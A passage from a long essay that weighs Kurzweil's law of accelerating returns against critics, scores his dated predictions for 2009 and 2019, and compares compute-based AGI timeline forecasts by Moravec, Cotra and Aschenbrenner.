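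Fitting S-curves too early tends to produce low ceilings like these. Modis's general point could still be right, because a succession of technologies can level off even if each one arrives on time. But he had no reliable way to tell when that would happen, and his failed forecasts give Kurzweil's supporters a fair reason to distrust claims that the slowdown has begun.

### Tuomi and the doubling time

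Tuomi's study of chips, described earlier, found slower and less regular progress than the popular versions of Moore's Law. Kurzweil replied in 2003 that transistor counts and clock speeds are only parts of the trend, and that the right measure is how much computation a dollar buys. That is a reasonable choice, since gains in price, speed and design multiply. But the result depends heavily on which gains go into the product. Kurzweil gives these doubling times in his 2005 book:

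| Measure | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|
| Components per square millimetre | 2.7 |
| Transistors per Intel processor | 2.0 |
| Instructions per second per processor | 1.8 |
| Transistors per dollar | 1.6 |
| Transistor switching cycles per dollar | 1.1 |

The last figure combines cheaper transistors with faster clocks. It assumes that every transistor does useful work in every cycle. Clock speeds had also stalled a year before the book appeared, and without faster clocks the doubling time goes back to 1.6 years.

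Kurzweil also compares two computers he had used. A machine at MIT in 1967 executed a quarter of a million instructions a second, and his 2004 notebook executed two billion at about a thousandth of the price. Performance for the price therefore improved about eight-million-fold, which is 23 doublings (Kurzweil counts 24) in 37 years, or one every 19 months. This rate lies between the one-year doubling he claimed for the present and the roughly three years that Tuomi found in some of his data. Comparing only two machines gives an average rate, so it cannot show whether the rate was rising.

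The economist Arnold Kling, summarising Tuomi, points out that such differences in doubling time matter greatly for long-range predictions like Kurzweil's. A millionfold improvement takes 20 doublings. This takes 20 years at one doubling a year, 32 years at one every 19 months and 60 years at one every three years. Growth is exponential at all three rates, so the slower doubling in Tuomi's figures can delay Kurzweil's dates by decades without showing that growth must end.

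### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged a different step in Kurzweil's argument. They argued that faster computers are not enough for human-level AI, because someone also has to write the software, which requires first understanding how human thinking works. They said this understanding does not grow exponentially, because the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, an effect they called the complexity brake.

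Kurzweil answered the same year that the brain's design is simpler than it looks. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes of information, which he estimates would compress to between 30 and 100 million. A complete description of an adult brain would take about a hundred million times more, so repeated patterns and learning must supply much of the detail. He also denied that software lags behind hardware. One planning problem was solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with a factor of about 43,000 due to better algorithms and about 1,000 due to faster processors.

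The genome argument limits how much information the initial design contains, but not how hard the design is to work out. A short program can take a very long time to understand. The software example is stronger, though a planning problem has a precise definition of success, which intelligence lacks.

Since then, AI has progressed by a route that neither side emphasised. Engineers trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text and got systems that converse, write software and solve mathematical problems, without first developing a theory of human thought. The complexity brake did not delay AI in the way Allen and Greaves expected, so on this point events have favoured Kurzweil's optimism more than their scepticism.

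Their broader point about research is still sound. The AI researcher François Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, argued that science needs ever more resources to keep advancing at a steady pace. He later added a note that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen provided supporting data. Harder research delays progress but does not limit how far it can go, and cheap AI systems that do research might make up for the added difficulty.

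### Limits, and what the 2045 date requires

Critics often compare technology to rabbits that reach a new continent, multiply and then run out of food. Kurzweil raises this comparison himself and answers that an evolutionary process draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources: its own accumulated results and the variety of its surroundings. He accepts that each technology has its limit, and that matter and energy do too, but argues that those last two limits are far away.

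In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that computing would not approach the physical limits of computation this century. But by the formula in the same essay, $1,000 would buy 10⁵⁰ calculations a second in about 2090, close to the maximum for Lloyd's ultimate laptop. Faster acceleration means that growth reaches the limits sooner. By 2005 Kurzweil expected computing to approach them late this century. He expects growth to continue only until computers have saturated the matter and energy in our region of the universe.

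Physical limits therefore rule out indefinite growth, as Kurzweil concedes. Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science writer, disputes the claim that the Singularity is inevitable. In "Machines of Loving Grace", a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever* (2025), he describes Kurzweil as treating an exponential trend as proof that the Singularity must come. Becker objects that exponential trends end, and that Moore's Law was never a law of nature because it depended on what companies chose to build. Becker is right, and the successor's failure to arrive supports his objection, but the objection doesn't establish whether the trend will end before 2045.

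Kurzweil's formula requires computing to become about 200 million times cheaper between 2023 and 2045. The CMOS ceiling described earlier allows only about a 2,300-fold reduction at today's electricity prices. Some other technology would have to supply the remaining factor of nearly 100,000 within two decades. The laws of physics allow that, but no such technology is close to replacing silicon in ordinary computers.

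## How Kurzweil's dated predictions have turned out

Kurzweil used the law of accelerating returns to make dated predictions, and many of the dates have passed. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in hundreds of short statements. One is that people commonly use translating telephones. By his own count, 86% of the predictions for 2009 were right. Other scorers have put his success rate between 7% and 42%, partly because they looked at different predictions and partly because they interpreted them differently.

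### Four attempts to score him

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 from one of his books. He marked 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a couple of years, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* cites an earlier version of his review, which listed 108 predictions from the same book and marked 102 of them as correct or essentially correct.

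Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted judges other than Kurzweil. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine people from LessWrong and Reddit returned 531 ratings. A separate group on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for tasks, gave harsher ratings. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

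In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and the same scale. He gave each of them 105 statements in random order, according to *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the results were much worse than for 2009, with 52% of the ratings "false" and another 15% "weakly false".

The software engineer Dan Luu gave Kurzweil the harshest score. Working alone, he judged 59 predictions for various dates up to 2019 and found four correct (*Futurist predictions*, 2022).

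| Scoring | Predictions | Judges | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 147 | Kurzweil | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong, for 2009 | 172 | 9 volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| Armstrong, for 2009 | 171 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong, for 2019 | 105 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |
| Luu, up to 2019 | 59 | Luu | 7% | 93% |

### Why the scores disagree

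Kurzweil read his own statements generously. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009, and he marked this as correct, citing, among other things, iPods worn on sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He called this essentially correct, and expected multi-core chips to push the number past a dozen because he counted each core as a computer. Armstrong told his volunteers to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood, and not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. Few readers in 1999 would have taken "embedded in clothing" to include gadgets carried in pockets.

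Predictions that came true late explain much less of the gap. Armstrong allowed until 2011 for the 2009 predictions to come true, and Kurzweil's score would still be 78% without the 12 predictions he called "essentially correct".

The scores also depend on how the scorer divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. Counting the halves as two predictions gives a success rate of 50%, although the interesting half was wrong. Armstrong also told the volunteers not to mark down trivial predictions.

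Luu, by contrast, counted a compound prediction as correct only if every part of it was true. He used the version of Wikipedia's list that Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited to support the 86% figure, and left out statements he found too vague. Most of the four predictions he judged correct were safe bets, such as that the world economy would not collapse. Other futurists also scored low by this standard, with the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon at 10%. Steve Yegge, a programmer who made predictions about his own industry, scored 50%, but Luu had picked him because he remembered Yegge's predictions as accurate.

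Luu also objects to how Armstrong combined the ratings. Armstrong added them all up, and Luu argues that he should have averaged the ratings for each prediction first. Only 3 of the 105 predictions for 2019 then round to "true", which is 3% instead of 12%. But averaging pulls every result towards the middle unless the judges are nearly unanimous, so the share that rounds to "false" also falls, from 52% to 30% (32 predictions). The 3% therefore mostly reflects disagreement among the judges and is no better than Armstrong's 12% as a measure of accuracy.

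None of the scorers hid Kurzweil's name from the judges, so the judges' opinions of him could have affected their ratings. A commenter on *Kurzweil's predictions*, an earlier LessWrong discussion, suggested using judges who did not know whose predictions they were rating. Some would rate each prediction as written, and others would rate its opposite. If 60% of the first group agreed that a technology was common and 60% of the second agreed that it was not, the prediction would be too vague to score.

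### Five predictions in detail

Kurzweil expected a top supercomputer to perform 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion operations a second) by 2009. The fastest machine at the end of that year managed about 1.8, roughly an eleventh of that. IBM's Sequoia had a theoretical peak of 20 petaflops in 2012, but reached only about 16 in the standard test. One critic called the prediction laughably wrong, while Kurzweil called it a few years off, and both had a point. To meet the prediction, the top speed had to double every nine months from 1999, but it took a little under thirteen months to double. At that rate, elevenfold growth takes a little under four years, so the prediction was early by about that long.

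His prediction for desktop computing did worse. He predicted that by 2019 a $4,000 computer (about $6,000 after inflation) would match his estimate of the human brain, 20 quadrillion calculations a second. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion, about 1,800 times too slow. A buyer could have done better with four of the best gaming graphics cards of 2018, at about $1,200 each, which together performed about 54 trillion operations a second at ordinary precision, or about 430 trillion at the lower precision that neural networks can use. The prediction was still too high by a factor of 370 or 46, respectively. At one doubling every 19 months, the rate found earlier for the years since 2000, it was nine to fourteen years early. Luu declined to score this prediction because Kurzweil had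 not defined a calculation.

Kurzweil predicted that people would commonly use telephones that translate speech by 2009. He concedes that none were on sale in June 2009, but points to several phone apps that came out in the following months, one of which became the most popular iPhone app in Japan within days. A new app that sells well is not yet in common use, and Luu considers translation of that period basically hopeless, so the prediction was false for 2009. It came true about fifteen years late, now that Apple, Samsung and Google all sell phones that translate calls as people speak.

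Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 people would be *beginning* to have relationships with automated personalities, as companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers. This was literally true, because the companion chatbot Replika already had millions of users. Luu used Wikipedia's summary, where the phrase is "deep relationships", which would have been much harder to defend in 2019. The social change came later. In a 2025 survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once.

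He also expected virtual artists to have emerged in all fields of the arts by 2019. Luu judged this not even close in spirit, which was fair at the time. Since 2022, AI systems have produced pictures, songs, stories and films on request. In 2025 a band called the Velvet Sundown passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify before its makers admitted that they had used AI to compose and sing the music. They also said that people had directed the project, so the prediction is still false if a virtual artist must work independently, but on a more ordinary reading it came true a few years late.

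Kurzweil argues that being off by a few years hardly matters, because his critics say the developments he predicts are decades or centuries away. That is a reasonable defense when comparing his view of the future with theirs. But he also writes that he took up forecasting to time his own inventions, since most inventions fail because they come too early or too late. By that standard, a translating telephone that arrives fifteen years late is a failure. Readers also can't correct his dates by adding a fixed delay, because the delays in these examples range from almost nothing to fifteen years. And most of his predictions stay true once they have come true, so his score will tend to rise with time, however accurate his dates were.

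### Did the numbers do better than the inferences?

Kurzweil regards his exponential graphs as perhaps his most important predictions, and wrote in 2010 that the trends had continued as he forecast. If he is right about the trends, his errors should come mainly from what he inferred from them about products and society.

The judges of the 2019 predictions agreed unanimously on only five statements. They marked all five false, and all five were about virtual reality that people could see, hear or touch. Displays and chips had improved enormously, but few people wanted to hold their phone calls in virtual reality. Dixon made the same kind of mistake when he correctly predicted cheaper phone lines and concluded that homes would have many of them. Kurzweil also drew the wrong economic conclusions. The New Atlantis quotes his prediction that by 2009 cheaper computing would bring continued economic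 expansion and falling prices outside the computer industry. American consumer prices did fall slightly in 2009, but because of a severe recession.

However, some of the numbers were also badly wrong, including those for the desktop computer and life expectancy. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu points out that the actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and was not accelerating. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology, but that his predictions about software were generally much better. This doesn't fit well with the theory that the graphs were his strength, since they mostly describe hardware.

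The existing scores don't allow a fair comparison between Kurzweil's numerical predictions and his predictions about products. Scorers can measure how far off a number was, but they usually mark a product prediction as simply true or false. The supercomputer prediction is false by that standard, though it missed its date by much less than the translating telephone prediction did. There are also few purely numerical predictions, and several depend on the same trend in chips, so they tend to succeed or fail together. A fairer test, which none of these four reviews used, would measure both kinds in years of delay, with a maximum for predictions that never come true.

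### Where 2029 and 2045 stand

Kurzweil still stands by his two main dates, 2029 for AI and 2045 for the singularity, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report published by itmania.hu in September 2026.

The 2029 prediction has had more than one meaning. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor staked $20,000 on whether a computer would by 2029 pass the Turing test, which means convincing judges in a written conversation that it is human. A language model has already passed an easier version. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego reported in 2025 that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. The bet's rules require each of three judges to question every candidate for two hours, which gives a machine far more chances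 to make a mistake.

Kurzweil's definition of AGI is much more demanding. According to *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, he means a computer that can do any job or task a person can, better and faster. Taken literally, that includes plumbing and nursing. Current forecasts use different definitions, so their dates differ.

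| Forecast | What counts as AGI | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Does any human job or task, better and faster | 2029 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a basic Turing test and two academic tests, and learns a difficult video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a complex model car, and does very well in exams and programming | October 2032 |
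| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts, and its dates are from July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good forecasting record. The survey's dates are medians that assume AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. The institute also says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

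So 2029 is plausible for a system that meets Metaculus' weaker definition but looks too early for one that meets Kurzweil's own. Still, expert opinion has moved a long way towards him. He recalls that when he first gave the date in 1999, a conference at Stanford thought human-level AI would take about a hundred years. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), the economist John Quiggin, who reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005, compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which always seems to be 20 years away. The comparison fits Kurzweil's predictions about ageing better than his 2029 date, which was 30 years away when he announced it and is now three. In 2001 he expected that by 2011 life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, and by 2016 he had moved this to 2029. RIA Novosti now quotes him as saying that ageing will be solved in five to ten years.

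The 2045 date is harder to judge because "singularity" has no agreed test. Kurzweil describes it as a millionfold expansion of human intelligence through merging with machines. He expects molecule-sized robots in the early 2030s to enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to computers elsewhere. Nobody has built anything close to such a robot. The 2029 prediction depends mainly on software, where he has often been early but broadly right. The 2045 prediction also depends on rapid progress in hardware and biology, where his forecasts have done worst.

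## From computer power to dates for human-level AI

Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI rest partly on an argument that other forecasters have made both before and after him. The forecaster estimates how much computation human-level intelligence needs, extends the trend in how much computation people can afford, and reads off the year when the second line crosses the first. If the requirement is R, people can now afford A, and A doubles every D years, the lines cross in

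D × log₂(R/A) years

Anyone can look up A and D in computer industry records. R is much harder to find because nobody has built human-level AI, so most forecasters have estimated R from the human brain.

### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reckoned that a retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina takes

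100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. Moravec himself called this extrapolation "risky" in his essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess, but had no separate evidence for it, so the check gives the estimate little support.

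By this estimate, the best supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of the brain's computing power. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec doubted that anyone would use one to imitate a single person. He therefore based his forecast on when a computer as powerful as the brain would cost about $1,000, which he expected before 2030. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) lists his earlier forecasts, which assumed other budgets.

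| Forecast made | Operations a second | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | Supercomputer | late 1990s |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

His estimate for the brain rose 100-fold, or 6.6 doublings, between the first row and the last. The budget fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, a difference of about 21 doublings. So the date moved mainly because he changed his assumption about what people would pay, which no measurement of the brain could have settled.

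The hardware arrived on time or early. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and passed 10¹³ operations a second, his 1988 estimate for the brain. A $30 million IBM Blue Gene later exceeded 10¹⁴, according to the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies. By 2018 a single $1,200 gaming card could reach 10¹⁴ at low precision.

None of these machines ran anything like human-level AI when it was new. Moravec had allowed for some delay. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, some twenty years after the hardware became cheap. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a partly imagined dialogue by the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010, which doesn't match the dates in Moravec's own account.

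### What a thousandfold error does to the date

A factor of 1,000 is almost exactly ten doublings. If the brain needs 1,000 times as much computation as the forecaster thinks, computers will match it ten years later than forecast if their power doubles every year, and twenty years later if it doubles every two years. The table starts from 500 million instructions per second, which is the computing power Moravec says was available to AI programs in 1998.

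| Brain estimate (operations a second) | Doublings needed | Date, doubling every year | Date, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 7.6 | 2006 | 2013 |
| 10¹⁴ | 17.6 | 2016 | 2033 |
| 10¹⁷ | 27.6 | 2026 | 2053 |

Moravec thought that computer power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. He forecast human-level AI in the 2020s, which is about the date that a steady 18-month doubling time would give.

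Supporters of this argument point out that an error in the brain estimate large enough to ruin most engineering calculations would shift the forecast date by only a decade or two. The doubling time matters about as much as the brain estimate, since changing it from one year to two moves the date in the middle row by nearly 18 years.

But estimates for the brain differ by far more than a factor of 1,000. In a 2020 report for the American foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He left a small chance that it takes more than 10²¹, a millionfold difference that would shift the date by twenty to forty years. Exponential growth reduces the effect of an error in R on the date, but the date will still be wrong if the right hardware arrives and nobody knows how to program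 it.

### Kurzweil's brain estimate and the year 2045

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by counting connections between neurons instead of scaling up from the retina. He assumed 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and 200 calculations a second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In 2001 he expected a $1,000 computer to reach this level in 2023. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he used 10¹⁶ and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by around 2020. For a simulation detailed enough to copy a particular person's mind, he gave a figure 1,000 times higher, 10¹⁹.

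The 2045 date comes from the same arithmetic. With 10¹⁰ people at 10¹⁶ calculations a second each, humanity as a whole performs 10²⁶. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much by the mid-2040s, and the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. A year's purchases would then add

(10¹² / 10³) × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations a second

which is a billion times all human thought. He set the singularity at this point. The billion is his choice, and nothing in the trend marks it out. A threshold of a million would have brought the singularity forward by about seven years on the formula he published in 2001.

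Hardware is well behind this schedule. In 2023, $1,000 bought 6 × 10¹³ operations a second, based on the earlier figure for Nvidia's H100, which was about 160 times short of 10¹⁶. If the number keeps doubling every 19 months, it will reach 10¹⁶ around 2035, some fifteen years late. Kurzweil linked his 2029 date for AI to this cheap hardware, but the date has held up much better, mainly because AI companies run their systems in data centres and never had to wait for a $1,000 machine.

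Yudkowsky raised a different problem at a talk Kurzweil gave in about 2004. He asked why Moore's Law would continue at the same pace for decades after computers matched human researchers, when those computers could do research thousands of times faster. As Yudkowsky recalls, Kurzweil answered that faster research by AI was what would keep the trend on track. The extra research would then have to offset the growing difficulty of new discoveries almost exactly, year after year. Kurzweil's growth curve has no term that changes when AI systems take over the research.

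### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to run a human-level mind. Producing one by machine learning takes far more, because the system must first process an enormous number of examples. Moravec recognized this in 1998 and suggested training robots once on large computers, then copying the result into smaller machines. However, his predicted date for human-level AI depended only on the smaller machines.

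Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the training compute directly. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), now called the biological anchors report, forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra warned that the report's numbers were still very much in flux.

An anchor is a biological quantity that might be close to the amount of computation needed for training. The simplest is the computation a brain does as a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 10⁹ seconds (some 30 years), this comes to 10²⁴ operations. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³. The largest anchor is all the computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹. (Scott Alexander's 2026 review of the report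 gives 10⁴⁵.) Three anchors in between, which together have 65% of the weight, are based on training a neural network about as powerful as the brain. They differ in how long the system must act before it learns whether it did well, from seconds to years. Another anchor uses the size of the human genome. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, Cotra kept 10% of the weight for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

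Her R is therefore a probability distribution, and so is the crossing date. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the share of R's distribution that lies below the largest training run anyone could afford by then. For example, if 30% of it lay below 10³⁰ operations, and that was the largest run developers could afford by 2035, the forecast would be a 30% chance by 2035.

Besides the price of chips, Cotra projected how much companies would be willing to spend on one training run and how much better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) reports the result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

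### Does enough computation bring intelligence?

All three forecasts assume that people with enough computation will manage to turn it into intelligence, which no hardware trend can establish. In the 1970s, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research and Moravec's adviser, believed instead that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs worth "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

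Moravec argued that AI programs had become more capable wherever researchers had been able to get more powerful computers. Vision programs running at 1 million instructions per second could follow a white line, and at 100 million they could follow a road. Programs that read printed text improved in the same way. He attributed AI's disappointing progress between 1960 and 1990 to a lack of computing power. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful over that period, but budgets shrank and more groups shared the money, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 million instructions per second.

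That explains the slow decades quite well, but not the decade that followed. Supercomputers passed his estimates of the brain's computing power in the 2000s, yet even the groups that could afford them didn't build human-level AI. Yudkowsky adds that if evolution's designs were so easy to match, computers should have matched a spider's vision and agility long before then.

The evidence changed when researchers found a method that kept improving with scale. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had over 100 times as many adjustable parameters as GPT-2 from the year before, and largely the same design. It could translate, answer questions and do simple sums after seeing a few examples, although nobody had trained it specifically for those tasks. The same year, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text falls by about 11% for every tenfold increase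 in training compute, as long as the model and its data grow too. Larger training runs have continued to bring broad gains since then.

McCarthy was right that the field lacked an idea in the 1970s, and probably in 2004 as well, but Moravec was also right that no idea of this kind would have got far on the computers of his day. The newer forecasts have a stronger basis than his because a method for turning computation into ability now exists. It is still uncertain how much computation is enough. Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, published by Open Philanthropy in 2023, explicitly assumes that some amount of compute would have sufficed to train AGI with the ideas of 2020. This is easy to accept for an amount as large as evolution used, but the date depends on whether a vastly smaller amount will do. Kaplan's law can't answer that, since it predicts a language model's error in predicting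 text and doesn't specify what level of error would correspond to human-level ability.

### Is the brain the right yardstick?

Yudkowsky objects to the whole method, whichever biological number it uses. In his view, when AGI arrives depends on the available hardware, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much hardware a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can graph the hardware, but they have no graph of the knowledge and almost no information about how much hardware each level of it requires. A large enough mistake about either one makes the predicted date useless.

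He illustrates this with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers first supply 20 watts to a computer. We can see this comparison is silly because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

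A review posted under Cotra's *Draft report* defends her on this point. The reviewer says the model assumes very little, because anyone who thinks that data or ideas are the real bottleneck can move the distribution for R or change how fast it shifts. That is true, but it also means that the model can return almost any date, depending on the user's opinion about R.

Yudkowsky's most concrete argument concerns algorithms. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the required compute every two to three years, which makes them about 50 times as efficient over 15 years. If so, researchers using the techniques of 2006 could have matched any AI system of 2021 with 50 times the computation. He found this absurd, and it does seem very unlikely. Neural networks of 2006 were hard to train beyond a few layers, so more computation would not have helped them much. Assuming a constant rate of improvement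 leaves out the possibility that a new method makes previously useless computation useful.

He also expected that forecasters who assume today's methods will tend to overestimate the computing power AGI requires, because knowledge accumulates. If AGI would take until 2050 with known methods, thousands of researchers have thirty years to find a faster way.

Yudkowsky also noted that 2050 was thirty years away in 2020, which fit the writer Charles Platt's rule that AI forecasts put the date about thirty years ahead. Kurzweil's 2029 date also fits the rule, as does Moravec's 2030, which was about thirty years away in 1998. The rule has worked less well lately, as Cotra's revisions show.

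### What happened to Cotra's numbers

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and found AI progress surprisingly fast. She has since joined METR, which measures AI abilities, and in early 2026 she wrote that the software engineering forecasts she had made a month earlier already felt much too conservative.

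In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) traces most of the original error to one input, the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. He relies on John Crox's comparison of the assumptions behind Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. The forecasts assumed that effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computing, but their assumed rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency was 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

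Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, falling 44-fold by 2019. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because researchers may improve faster on a narrow test than on general ability. This correction went the wrong way, since growth of 200% a year means halving every seven or eight months. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where more remains to improve.

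Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI in her model at about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Covering that distance takes 22 years at a steady growth rate of 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold, a difference of ten years. A thousandfold error in R moves the date by only five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one. Critics spent much of their effort on the strange anchors, but removing all except the most plausible one hardly changes the result. When Crox put the new growth figures into Davidson's model, its date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. It moved to about 2030 only after he also lowered the compute requirement, based on his own estimate of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate.

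This result supports the model's structure but suggests that its error bars were too narrow, because the original forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical estimate. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, had pointed out in 2022 that Cotra used a wide distribution for R but single values for the price of computing and the rate of algorithmic progress. The forecast therefore left out uncertainty about the numbers that mattered most.

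In the corrected version, the figure of 10.7 is less certain than it looks, because researchers can't count algorithmic efficiency the way they count chips and have to infer it by comparing models. Nobody has confirmed R either, because AGI has not arrived. Alexander admits that the average of the anchors may be near a sensible value by luck. He concludes that Yudkowsky was right to predict an earlier date, although the new kind of AI Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, and progress came mostly from the approach Cotra had assumed.

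### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay widely read in the AI industry, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude of effective compute. He used earlier AI models as the yardstick instead of the brain.

Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that effective computation, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. In the trends he extended, computing power and algorithms each contributed roughly half an order of magnitude a year. He expected another three to six orders of magnitude over the next four years, with five as his best guess, and so a similar jump in ability. He added gains he called "unhobbling", such as letting a model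 reason at length or use a computer, which make its existing ability more useful without a larger training run. He concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that AI models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

This avoids Yudkowsky's complaint about biology, since it compares AI systems only with other AI systems. But it still depends on R, which is now the claim that one more jump of the same size leads from a good student to a professional researcher. The evidence for that claim is an analogy with school ages and a line through very few models. The abilities that distinguish a researcher, such as working on one problem for months, may not lie on that line. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a more measurable substitute. Its model, updated in August 2026, sets the required effective compute from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks that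 AI systems can complete.

Aschenbrenner's inputs have held up so far. Epoch AI's figures, as Alexander quotes them, come to 0.56 orders of magnitude a year for computation and 0.48 for algorithms. They agree with his partly because he drew on Epoch's earlier estimates of the same trends. At that pace, the two together would grow by about 4.1 orders of magnitude in the four years to the end of 2027, which is below his best guess but within his range. Models that reason at length appeared within months of the essay, as he had expected. He later founded an investment fund named after the essay, so he now has a financial stake in the forecast.

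His dates also have a time limit, unlike the older forecasts. Much of the growth came from companies rapidly raising their spending on each training run, and he expected these increases to become unaffordable by about the early 2030s. He argued that if AGI has not arrived by then, each further tenfold increase will take much longer, and AGI could arrive many years later.

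## What AI training needs and where it could run short

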